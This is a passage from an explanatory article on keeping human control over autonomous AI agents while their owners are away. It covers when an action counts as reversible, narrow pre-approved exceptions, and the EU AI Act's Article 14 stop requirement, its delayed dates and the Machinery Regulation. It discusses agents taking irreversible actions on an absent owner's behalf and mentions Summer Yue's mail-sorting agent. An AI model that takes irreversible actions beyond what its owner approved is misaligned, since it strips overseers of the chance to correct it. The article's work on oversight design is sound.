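An action counts as reversible only if the owner will be back in time to reverse it. A trash folder that keeps mail for 30 days protects someone on an overnight flight but not someone on a six-week expedition. Free cancellation until 6 PM doesn't help an owner whose plane lands at 9 PM. The app could ask for a return time before the owner leaves and treat an action as irreversible if the deadline for undoing it falls before then.

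Waiting can also cause problems, such as a late fee on an unpaid bill. An owner could approve a narrow exception, such as "Pay the electricity bill if it is under $150." These rules combine practice from machinery with distinctions between the effects of an agent's actions, and they would need testing with real agents and absent owners. Their main weakness is that the harness has to classify each action correctly, which is hard for shell commands.

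### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to safely halt AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act's rule on human oversight, whose current text is given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state".

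The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The Act qualifies the requirement with the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 gives no time limit for the halt and doesn't define a safe state. A draft revision of IEC 62745 defines a safe state as a "condition which continues to preserve safety". Under that definition, a condition that is safe for a minute but dangerous overnight would not qualify. The draft could still change, and it concerns machinery.

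The article doesn't say where the overseer must be, either. It does require systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This requirement is about what the design makes possible, so it probably doesn't oblige anyone to stay awake while an agent works at night. But a provider could hardly call oversight effective if the system ran all night and the only stop button was in a locked office.

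These duties do not apply yet. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

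*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education and access to essential services among the Annex III uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore probably need a stop that meets Article 14, while Summer Yue's agent, which sorted one person's mail, probably would not.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for manufacturers of physical machines, including a remote supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse trucks. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. It does not cover software that only sorts email or edits files on an ordinary computer.

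The 2026 changes also moved the AI Act's high-risk requirements for machinery into this regulation, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Commission must add safety rules to the regulation that reflect those requirements, including the stop provision in the Act's Article 14. An independent guide, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for the added rules to apply. A manufacturer of driverless trucks will therefore have to meet the existing machinery rules in January 2027 and the added AI requirements about a year and a half later.
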